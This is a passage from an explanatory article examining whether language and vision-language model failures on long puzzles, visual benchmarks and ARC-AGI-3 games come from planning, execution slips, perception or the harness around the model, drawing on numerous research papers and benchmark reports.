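Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models Apple tested must have known the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves. To test execution alone, they gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or prior knowledge.

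Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Mistakes also became more frequent as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were correct, and got worse the more wrong answers the researchers planted. They seem to have continued the pattern in the earlier answers, including the errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't do this, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

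Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without any written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek V3 managed at most six. Adding numbers is more forgiving than moving discs because the order doesn't matter, but the experiment shows that length alone can make a model fail even when it has the plan and can do each step.

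*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an example of such a slip. A model was sorting the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 by swapping neighbours. After one correct swap it had 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, and it chose to swap the second and third numbers. That should have given 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but the model wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 and carried on from the wrong list. On longer problems, models also got stuck in loops. One alternated between the same two lists from step 15 onwards.

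### A million moves without an error

If the trouble is in execution, checking each step should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode. Each call gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and repeated the request for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It solved the puzzle without error.

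Voting works because independent errors rarely agree. If a model is right with probability p on each try, and the system waits for a lead of k votes, its chance of getting all s steps right is at least

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

When p is 99.9% and k is 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps, so a run of a million moves succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of completing that run at the same accuracy is practically zero.

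This succeeded where solving in stages had failed because Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy, which neither Su's group nor Dellibarda Varela's had done. Shojaee and colleagues had supplied algorithms, but these were harder to follow. Their algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi was recursive, meaning that it solves each puzzle by first solving a smaller one, so a model has to keep track of many unfinished sub-puzzles. Their algorithm for Checker Jumping tries moves and backtracks when they fail, which leaves the model to do all the searching. Shojaee and colleagues understate this work when they call it the mere execution of prescribed steps.

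A strategy alone didn't help the models Apple tested, and shorter stages alone didn't help Gemini, but a weaker model succeeded with a simple strategy, single steps and voting combined. This resembles the invented example of the system that needed both readable input and memory, though only loosely, because the models and prompts differed. The models probably already knew the strategy, since Meyerson and colleagues report that it is the one models suggest most often when they aren't given one.

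### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and asked for one move per call. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors at a low, even rate, at most 8% on any step with up to 12 discs. Most of these errors were wrong choices of move. On Checker Jumping, it got most steps right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer on those steps.

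On those steps, o4-mini usually chose a legal move and then miscopied the board, leaving out one red checker from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Different models got different steps wrong, so the difficulty doesn't seem to lie in the puzzle itself. Discs have numbers in the prompt, while checkers are just rows of the letters R and B. Pushkin and Abbé suspect, but haven't tested, that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors. If they are right, part of the failure comes from how the prompt represents the board, much as splitting numbers into tokens caused some arithmetic failures.

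Letting the model look ahead did help. When the votes disagreed, the system asked for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and counted votes across these longer answers. With 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% to 76%. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 on each side, which take 323 moves. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so they can probably do better than this.

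Most failures on long puzzles disappear when models can use tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models solved about 1% of the deepest problems on their own and 44 of 50 when they could run code.

### How far unreliable execution explains the results

For the Tower of Hanoi, unreliable execution fits the evidence better than either side's original claim. The models had a method and enough room to write the moves. They made dozens of correct moves before the first wrong one, and a weaker model made a million correct moves when each call covered one step and the system corrected errors by voting among answers. The cause of loops like those Su and colleagues saw is less certain. Models without reasoning might repeat their own bad moves just as they repeated planted errors in Sinha's experiment, but they had no strategy to follow, so they may also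 have planned badly.

River Crossing needs a different explanation. A model that failed 95% of the time on 11 crossings through random slips alone would have to get almost a quarter of its crossings wrong, too often to call these occasional slips. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. Whatever the reason, the models of early 2025 that failed at three pairs apparently couldn't find a plan.

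In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that bad planning is the main cause of failure on long tasks in general. Their agents, mostly using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by following links through a database. The agents often chose a first step that looked good but led nowhere, and they rarely recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first step, agents that chose one step at a time did as well as those that looked ahead. This is good evidence for tasks where the agent has to find its own route, but it can't explain why models fail when they already have the plan.

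Researchers still disagree about whether an execution failure is a failure of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues say that it shouldn't count as an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues regard carrying out logical steps reliably as part of reasoning, and compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a maths exam. As with mental arithmetic, the answer depends on what the test is for. A slip at move 40 is an auxiliary factor if the test is meant to show whether a model understands the Tower of Hanoi, but it is a relevant failure if the test is meant to show whether the model can carry out 255 dependent steps without help.

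## When a model fails on pictures, does it fail to see or to reason?

o4-mini left out a checker while copying a row, even though its prompt gave the whole board in text. A model working from a picture may fail to extract the right board from the image, or may represent it correctly somewhere in its network but not use it. Both problems can look like bad reasoning in the final answer.

### From pixels to an answer

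Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns them into vision tokens, each of which is a long list of numbers. A projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes the vision tokens together with the question. In the notation of *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, this is

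H = F([φ(E(I)); T])

where I is the image, E the encoder, φ the projector, T the text, F the language model, and H the numbers from which it produces its answer.

Information can be lost at each stage. Many models merge neighbouring patches to save computation, which can erase small details. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that the middle layers of an encoder held more information about the slant of a surface than its final output did. The projector may blur distinctions that the encoder made. Even if all the information reaches the language model, the model may not use it.

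A model that fails on a picture can sometimes succeed when only the picture is changed. *SemVink* (2025) used images with hidden content, which people can find by squinting or stepping back. With no change to their weights, models that missed the content in the full-size image found it in a shrunken copy, which contained far fewer near-identical vision tokens.

### Describing the puzzle before solving it

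The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AI companies cite ARC scores as evidence of reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that vision-language models fail such puzzles mainly because they see them badly. They point out that people also find an ARC puzzle much harder when it is written out as rows of numbers.

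They had a model describe each image in words, then had a model solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images. The describer saw only one image at a time, so it couldn't compare "before" with "after" and reveal the rule in its descriptions. Besides Mini-ARC, which has small grids, they used Bongard-LOGO and ACRE. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver has to find what one set of line drawings has in common and another set lacks. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

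| Test | Model | Images only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, the stronger model, write the descriptions for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA's score rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o scored from the images alone. The weaker model could therefore do most of the reasoning when it had a good description. But ACRE requires little reasoning once the objects are listed, and they didn't try this pairing on the harder grid puzzles.

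They also read the models' reasoning on a sample of tasks and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. In the runs without descriptions, perception accounted for 103 of 120 failures. However, they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, the failure counted only as perception. On the same number of tasks with descriptions, perception errors fell from 103 to 62, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34, so total failures fell only from 120 to 96. Perception went wrong first in about 80% of the failures, but better perception would have fixed a smaller share of them.

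Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in the table entirely to better perception. But GPT-4o wrote its own descriptions, so they could include only what it was able to see. If the descriptions helped, the model already had some of the necessary information when it failed without them. Writing them also gave it more forward passes and intermediate text to work from, much like a chain of thought.

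### Counting the failures that each repair recovers

In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this approach into a general measure called PARA (Perception and Reasoning Attribution). They start with F, the set of benchmark questions that a model gets wrong, and try two repairs on each.

To improve perception, a stronger model describes the image in exhaustive detail without seeing the question. The original model then answers from this description, once with the image and once without it. P is the set of failures that it now gets right either way. To improve reasoning, the roles are reversed. The original model describes the image without seeing the question, and the stronger model answers from that description. R is the set of failures that the stronger model gets right, provided it can also answer from the image itself. Then

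perceptual headroom = |P| / |F|

reasoning headroom = |R| / |F|

where the bars mean the number of questions in a set. Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna as the stronger models, and counted a failure as recovered if the help of either one worked.

The reasoning repair is fair only if a model's description preserves what the model saw. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared each model's score from the images with its score from its own descriptions alone. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower with the descriptions, depending on the model. Across all pairs of model and benchmark, R² was 0.97, meaning that a linear fit to the image scores explained 97% of the variation in the description scores. These results are better evidence about total scores than about single questions. Easy benchmarks produce high scores in both conditions and hard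 ones produce low scores, which raises R², and a model can get the same total by answering different questions correctly.

They tested four models on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. On average, better descriptions fixed 43% to 48% of a model's failures, and better reasoning fixed 33% to 43%. Individual results varied widely. Each cell below lists perceptual headroom, then reasoning headroom, both in per cent.

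| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 43 / 20 | 42 / 13 | 38 / 19 | 35 / 16 |
| MathVista | 24 / 9 | 15 / 6 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 9 |
| MathVerse | 21 / 34 | 20 / 29 | 19 / 21 | 19 / 23 |
| MMMU | 41 / 64 | 46 / 57 | 51 / 52 | 47 / 54 |
| MME | 55 / 70 | 38 / 47 | 55 / 53 | 79 / 51 |

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to why a particular model fails on it. MathVista is meant to test mathematical reasoning about charts and diagrams, but perception was the larger bottleneck for all four models. On MathVerse, which also uses mathematical diagrams, reasoning was the larger bottleneck for all four. On MME, a broad test of visual skills, the larger bottleneck depended on the model.

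The two percentages don't have to add up to 100, because P and R overlap. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, each repair recovered 73% of Qwen3-VL-2B's failures. Together they recovered 86%, so for 60% of the failures either repair alone was enough. A strong reasoner can sometimes work around a poor description, and a clear description can make the problem easier for a weak reasoner. Blaming such a failure on seeing alone or reasoning alone would be arbitrary.

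On MathVista, by contrast, the two repairs, applied separately, recovered a total of only 18% to 26% of the failures, depending on the model. Perception was the larger bottleneck only among those recovered failures. Some of the remaining failures may need both repairs at once. PARA would miss these because it never combines the better description with the better reasoner.

The comparison also favors classifying failures as perceptual. With two describers, each tried with and without the image, a failure gets up to four chances to count as perceptual and only two to count as a reasoning failure. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of the extra attempts will succeed by luck.

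A stronger describer may also reveal the answer. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an economics question asks for real GDP where two curves cross. Qwen3-VL-4B placed the crossing at 500. When given GPT-5.6-Luna's description, which said that each curve passes through about (400, 600), Qwen answered 400. The describer had not seen the question, but a diagram like this exists to show where the curves cross, so an exhaustive description is likely to include that point. Choosing it from all the points on the two curves is a good part of solving the problem, although reporting it could also count as accurate seeing, since the point is in the picture.

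PARA seems to measure something real, because its results correlate with how much models gain from further training. When Yang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, the models tended to improve less on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom, and more on benchmarks where the reasoning repair covered more of the recoverable failures.

### The same problem as text and as a picture

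A picture of typed text is a useful test case because it contains only words. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, gave four small open models 500 mathematics problems as ordinary text and as images of the same text. The images lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. When each model first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its own transcription, all four scored within about two points of their text scores.

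The models could evidently read the problems, and could solve more of them than they did from the images. Lau and colleagues call this a gap in "reasoning access", meaning that an image engages the model's reasoning less well than the same words do in text. The gap persists in larger models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored an average of 7.5 points lower when the questions came as images.

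Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the text correctly in 92.36% of its wrong answers from images. This figure is weaker evidence against misreading than it looks. The model got 144 problems wrong from images, but it would have got about 122 wrong from text, so the images added only about 22 failures. It had misread 11 of the 144 problems, so misreading could explain up to half of the increase. The transcription result counts against this explanation, because any misreadings would have carried over into the transcriptions.

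Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reading, Not Thinking* that models do worse on images because they write less. The models' outputs were 5 to 19 times shorter for images than for text and skipped the step-by-step working, even though there was room for it. InternVL3-8B solved 78.0% of the GSM8K word problems from text and 42.5% from images, but 87.9% when it transcribed the image in one request and solved the problem in another. Lau and colleagues say that output length doesn't explain the gap they found. This may be because they had told their models to reason.

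Part of the gap comes from the test images. Sun and colleagues found that the font alone could change accuracy by up to 47 points, and that handwriting lowered it most. On questions about scientific articles, most models did better with images of the real pages than with plain text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with plain text and 77.3% with the page images.

These results make the earlier maze study, in which models did far better when they also had a text description, harder to interpret. The description may have supplied information the models couldn't see, or put what they did see into a form they could use.

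### What the encoder holds and what the model answers

Looking inside the network can help show whether a model failed to see or to reason. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the information in a model's image encoder with the full model's answers. In one task, the model is given a photograph with a marked point and has to choose the same point from four options in a second photograph, taken from another angle or in different light. To answer from the encoder alone, they compared its numbers for the marked patch in the first photograph with its numbers for each of the four options, and chose the most similar option.

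With an encoder called DINOv2, this simple comparison was right 81.9% of the time. A full vision-language model built on the same encoder, with the encoder's weights unchanged, scored 17.0%. When Fu and colleagues replaced the photographs with a blank image, the full model scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing. When the task was to judge which of two objects is closer to the camera, the encoder scored 88.7%, the full model 65.3%, and the full model with a blank image 59.7%. The depth comparison is less even, because Fu and colleagues had trained an extra component to read depth from the encoder, whereas the matching task needed no training.

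They then looked for where the visual information was lost. They could still read it out of the projector and the layers of the language model, with some sharp drops in the last layer. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only a little. They also trained each part separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of weights each time, and training the language model helped most on nearly every task. The failures therefore came mostly from not using the information the encoder had captured.

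Later models show the same pattern. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a probe could read the correct depth order from a Qwen model's internal numbers in 99.0% of the misleading scenes tested, but the model answered correctly in 42.8%. *Sophon* (2026) traced spatial information as far as the position where the model produces its answer, but the open models it tested scored only 35% to 55% before further training.

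One reason may be that models mainly use what they can name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, asked models to find a marked shape among four shapes in a second picture. With random squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 29.0% of the time, though comparing its internal numbers directly gave the right answer 74.2% of the time. When they taught it arbitrary names for the squiggles, such as "cup" and "anchor", its score rose to 86.0%. When they trained it to compare shapes, it scored 98.7% on squiggles it had never seen, and the skill carried over to pictures of mazes. So the architecture can support visual comparison, but ordinary training had not taught this model to do it well.

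A written description is also a poor substitute for seeing a squiggle. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason in writing lowered its score on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, because it made up descriptions that led it to wrong answers. PARA's check on descriptions probably worked as well as it did because most benchmark images show things that have names.

Probes have weaknesses besides not showing whether the model uses the information. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that researchers need control tasks to interpret a probe's accuracy, and that differences between layers don't measure how much information is lost. What a probe finds also depends on its design. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes work in which one kind of probe could tell which colour belonged to which shape, while another that averaged over the whole picture did poorly in cluttered scenes. Some failures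 also start in the encoder. Fu and colleagues note that people still beat image encoders at judging three-dimensional shape, and that when InternVL's encoder could not easily do a task, the full model couldn't compensate.

### Is picking out objects part of the reasoning?

Wang and colleagues define perception as recognising meaningful objects and reasoning as finding patterns among them. They prompted the describer to look for what people notice, such as objects, shapes and colours. But Chollet built ARC on basic human assumptions about the world, including that scenes consist of objects. If seeing a grid as "a green shape next to a yellow square" is part of what ARC tests, the describer has already done some of the test by identifying the shape and the square.

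*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same style. The models received the puzzles either as images or as grids of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% from numbers and 5.6% from images, while people solved 73% from images. Python tools raised o3's score on images to 29.2%, probably because it could analyse the picture with image-processing software. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong.

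Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. With images and tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for 29.2%. Its score on images therefore understates how often it found the intended rule.

The scores on number grids have the opposite problem. About 27% of o3's correct answers rested on a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The models' rules mentioned objects less often than people's did, and cells, rows and values more often. The models had every cell in readable form, so misread cells can't explain this. The text format might, because it hides which cells are vertical neighbours. Nobody has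 tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts.

Picking out objects as people do may well be part of the cognition that ARC is meant to test, but difficulty doing so can't explain most of o3's trouble with images. The number grids didn't mark the objects either, yet o3 solved more than half of the puzzles from those grids, even excluding answers that rested on unintended or wrong rules.

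## How much of an agent's score belongs to the software around the model?

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark, replaced static puzzles with small games that take many moves, so a model needs a harness to play them. In September 2026 the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% on these games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### What a harness does at each turn

A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so the information it has about earlier moves depends on what the harness includes in the next request. On each turn, the harness builds a prompt from the instructions, the history and the latest observation. The model writes its reasoning and then its reply, and commercial models usually keep the two separate. The harness finds an action in the reply, carries it out and adds the result to the history. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* documents a harness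 in which the reply can be structured data or ordinary text that contains the name of an action. If the structured data is malformed, this harness requests another reply.

This loop can lose information in several ways. The harness may keep the model's reply but discard the reasoning behind it, so the model can later see what it did but not why. The history also grows until it no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some harnesses then delete the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation. Others use compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary that may omit something important. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that each compaction can leave out details about why an earlier fix failed.

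### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. Each position is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on any cell, but nobody explains what these do or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

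The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, its score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops the attempt at about five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches the baseline on the first level of a five-level game but finishes no others scores 6.7% for the game. The leading models all averaged 0.5% or less at launch, so they finished few levels or took far more actions than the baseline to finish them.

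ARC Prize wanted to measure the models and not the engineering around them, so it announced that official scores would not use a harness. It still needed a minimal one to show the model each frame, but this offered no tools. The prompt included the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," as a hint to write down anything worth remembering.

The case for keeping harnesses out was based on an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. A harness built at Duke raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize concluded that models could perceive the frames and use the interface, and that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The first conclusion is sound for the game Opus solved. But the Duke harness let the model write and run code, so the gain could have come from hand-made strategies, calculation, or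 a place to store what the model had learned.

### What ARC Prize saw in the replays

ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In one game the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern. By the sixth step Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined these into a plan. Models also mistook new games for old ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. A model could also win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first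 level of another game in 37 actions while holding the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. It lost the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, because it kept that theory.

Opus tended to settle on a theory early and keep it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In a game with mirrored movement, for example, it named the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize read both patterns as failures to turn observations into a working model of the game, which would place the fault in the models' thinking.

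### What the harness had thrown away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which puzzled its developers because it had beaten Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

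The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit within that limit, and many attempts ran to hundreds of actions.

OpenAI switched to an interface that retained the reasoning between moves and replaced the truncation with compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

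Because the score squares efficiency, Sol could have nearly tripled its score by finishing the same levels with 41% fewer actions. But Sol also got further, finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so its result can't show whether the lost reasoning or the lost history lowered the score more. OpenAI also sells the interface it recommends, which made an outside check useful, and ARC Prize provided one in September.

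### Reading the replays again

A model that has lost its memory can leave traces that look like those of a model that cannot learn. GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered, which is what one would expect from a player that can't see its earlier reasoning.

A change ARC Prize made to its prompt on 1 June strengthens this suspicion. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, had been replying with only an action, such as "ACTION1", without thinking out loud. The harness carried forward only the replies, so these models had no notes from earlier turns. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to state explicitly that the context would carry over, but it did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The six almost certainly included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, since ARC Prize had listed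 four models at launch and these two followed.

GPT-5.5's scored run returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed a separate run in an "analysis mode" that encouraged the model to describe what it was thinking. If those descriptions stayed in the history, the model had a better memory in that run than in the one that scored 0.43%, so its behaviour in the traces may not explain the score.

Forgetting is a less plausible explanation for Opus 4.7's failures. The model did think out loud, and it typically failed by holding on to a false theory, which requires some memory of the theory. In the bucket game, it made both discoveries within six steps, well before truncation could have removed either.

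Longer runs are harder to interpret. Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, spent about 490 actions on one level while cycling through five theories that contradicted one another. ARC Prize interpreted this as commitment to a wrong sub-goal. But if the limit OpenAI found in July was already in place, Opus 4.8 no longer had access to most of the evidence against the theories it had abandoned.

OpenAI did not rerun GPT-5.5 or any Opus model with the new settings. Its experiment shows that lost memory can produce failures like those in the replays, but not how many of those failures lost memory caused. Rerunning the diagnosed models on the same games would have been a much better test of ARC Prize's interpretation.

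### What would make the comparison fair?

ARC Prize first defended its standardised setup as the way to treat every company's model alike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet then ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a provider offers to all its customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

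Chollet's rule seems right, because retained reasoning contains no hints about any game, whereas a hand-written maze strategy does. Using identical software for every model is not necessarily fairer, because a harness that keeps only the visible reply favours models that write out their reasoning there.

The comparison with people has a similar flaw. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that humans and AI received identical information, but a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago, and the harness prevented Sol from doing so. The models could leave themselves written notes, though, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

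OpenAI's result also led to an unfair comparison in the other direction. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier, but Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the official semi-private ones. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If its semi-private score had grown by the same factor as its public score, which rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's.

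It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder, with higher scores expected on the semi-private set. Either way, scores from the two sets shouldn't be ranked together.

### One model with two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it with both kinds of harness on the semi-private games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

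| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The gap was about 36 points or more at every setting. Effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores lie within 3.2 points, but with the Standard harness they range over 45 points. A model benefits much more from extra thinking when it must reconstruct its understanding of the game on every move than when it can pick up where it left off.

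The Standard runs also cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. Across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

The one exception to this pattern is that, with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps without hidden reasoning the model wrote more of its thinking into the reply, which the harness preserved. But each score comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be chance.

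The adapter supplied no strategy and no knowledge of the rules, so Astra still had to discover both. ARC Prize found that Astra, at max effort with this harness, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If the missing peripheral was memory, restoring it let the model use an ability it already had.

The Standard harness also measures how well a model decides what to write down. Astra developed a compact code for its notes, which recorded the coordinates of each control and listed planned changes in order. ARC Prize argues that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to win with only such notes. The two scores show how well the model does with notes alone and with the memory its developer designed for it. They are useful even if we leave open the philosophical question of whether the model's retained reasoning or its harness is part of the mind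 being tested.

### How much came from the better model?

News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

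The estimated size of this improvement assumes that the Standard harness stayed much the same from July to September. ARC Prize's descriptions agree on the main point, that the model's visible notes carry over and its hidden reasoning doesn't. The only announced change to the prompt came on 1 June, before either test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) last records a change to the scoring in April, but it covers the game software, not the benchmarking harness. ARC Prize's September account doesn't mention the 175,000-character limit, so that limit may have changed.

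Spending limits may also have differed. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run cost more than that, and the most expensive cost almost five times the cap. If the cap was strictly enforced for an earlier model, it could have ended some games before the model had used its allotted moves.

With these reservations, the published scores fill three cells of a table like the earlier one for readable input and memory.

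| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra, best setting | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with the better model in the Standard harness added 54.9 points, and then switching to the better harness added another 37.2. The split could be different if the harness were changed first. Sol's gain on the public games suggests it would have scored about 22% with the better harness. If so, averaging the two orders credits the model with about 66 of the 92 points and the harness with about 26.

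That division changes with the settings. With Astra set to low effort, the same calculation attributes about 48 points to the harness and about 43 to the model. Astra's score with the adapter is also so close to 100% that an even better model could not have scored much higher. Anyone who claims that an agent's performance is "mostly the harness" or "mostly the model" should say which models, harnesses and settings they compared.

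Anthropic's models also improved sharply. On the official test, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% in June. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, before ARC Prize began publishing separate scores for two harnesses. The page doesn't name the harness used for that run, so this is slightly weaker evidence than the comparison between Sol and Astra.

A new model can also score higher because it was trained on similar tasks. The Decoder describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule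 out a broader gain in reasoning.

### When a harness adds little or gets in the way

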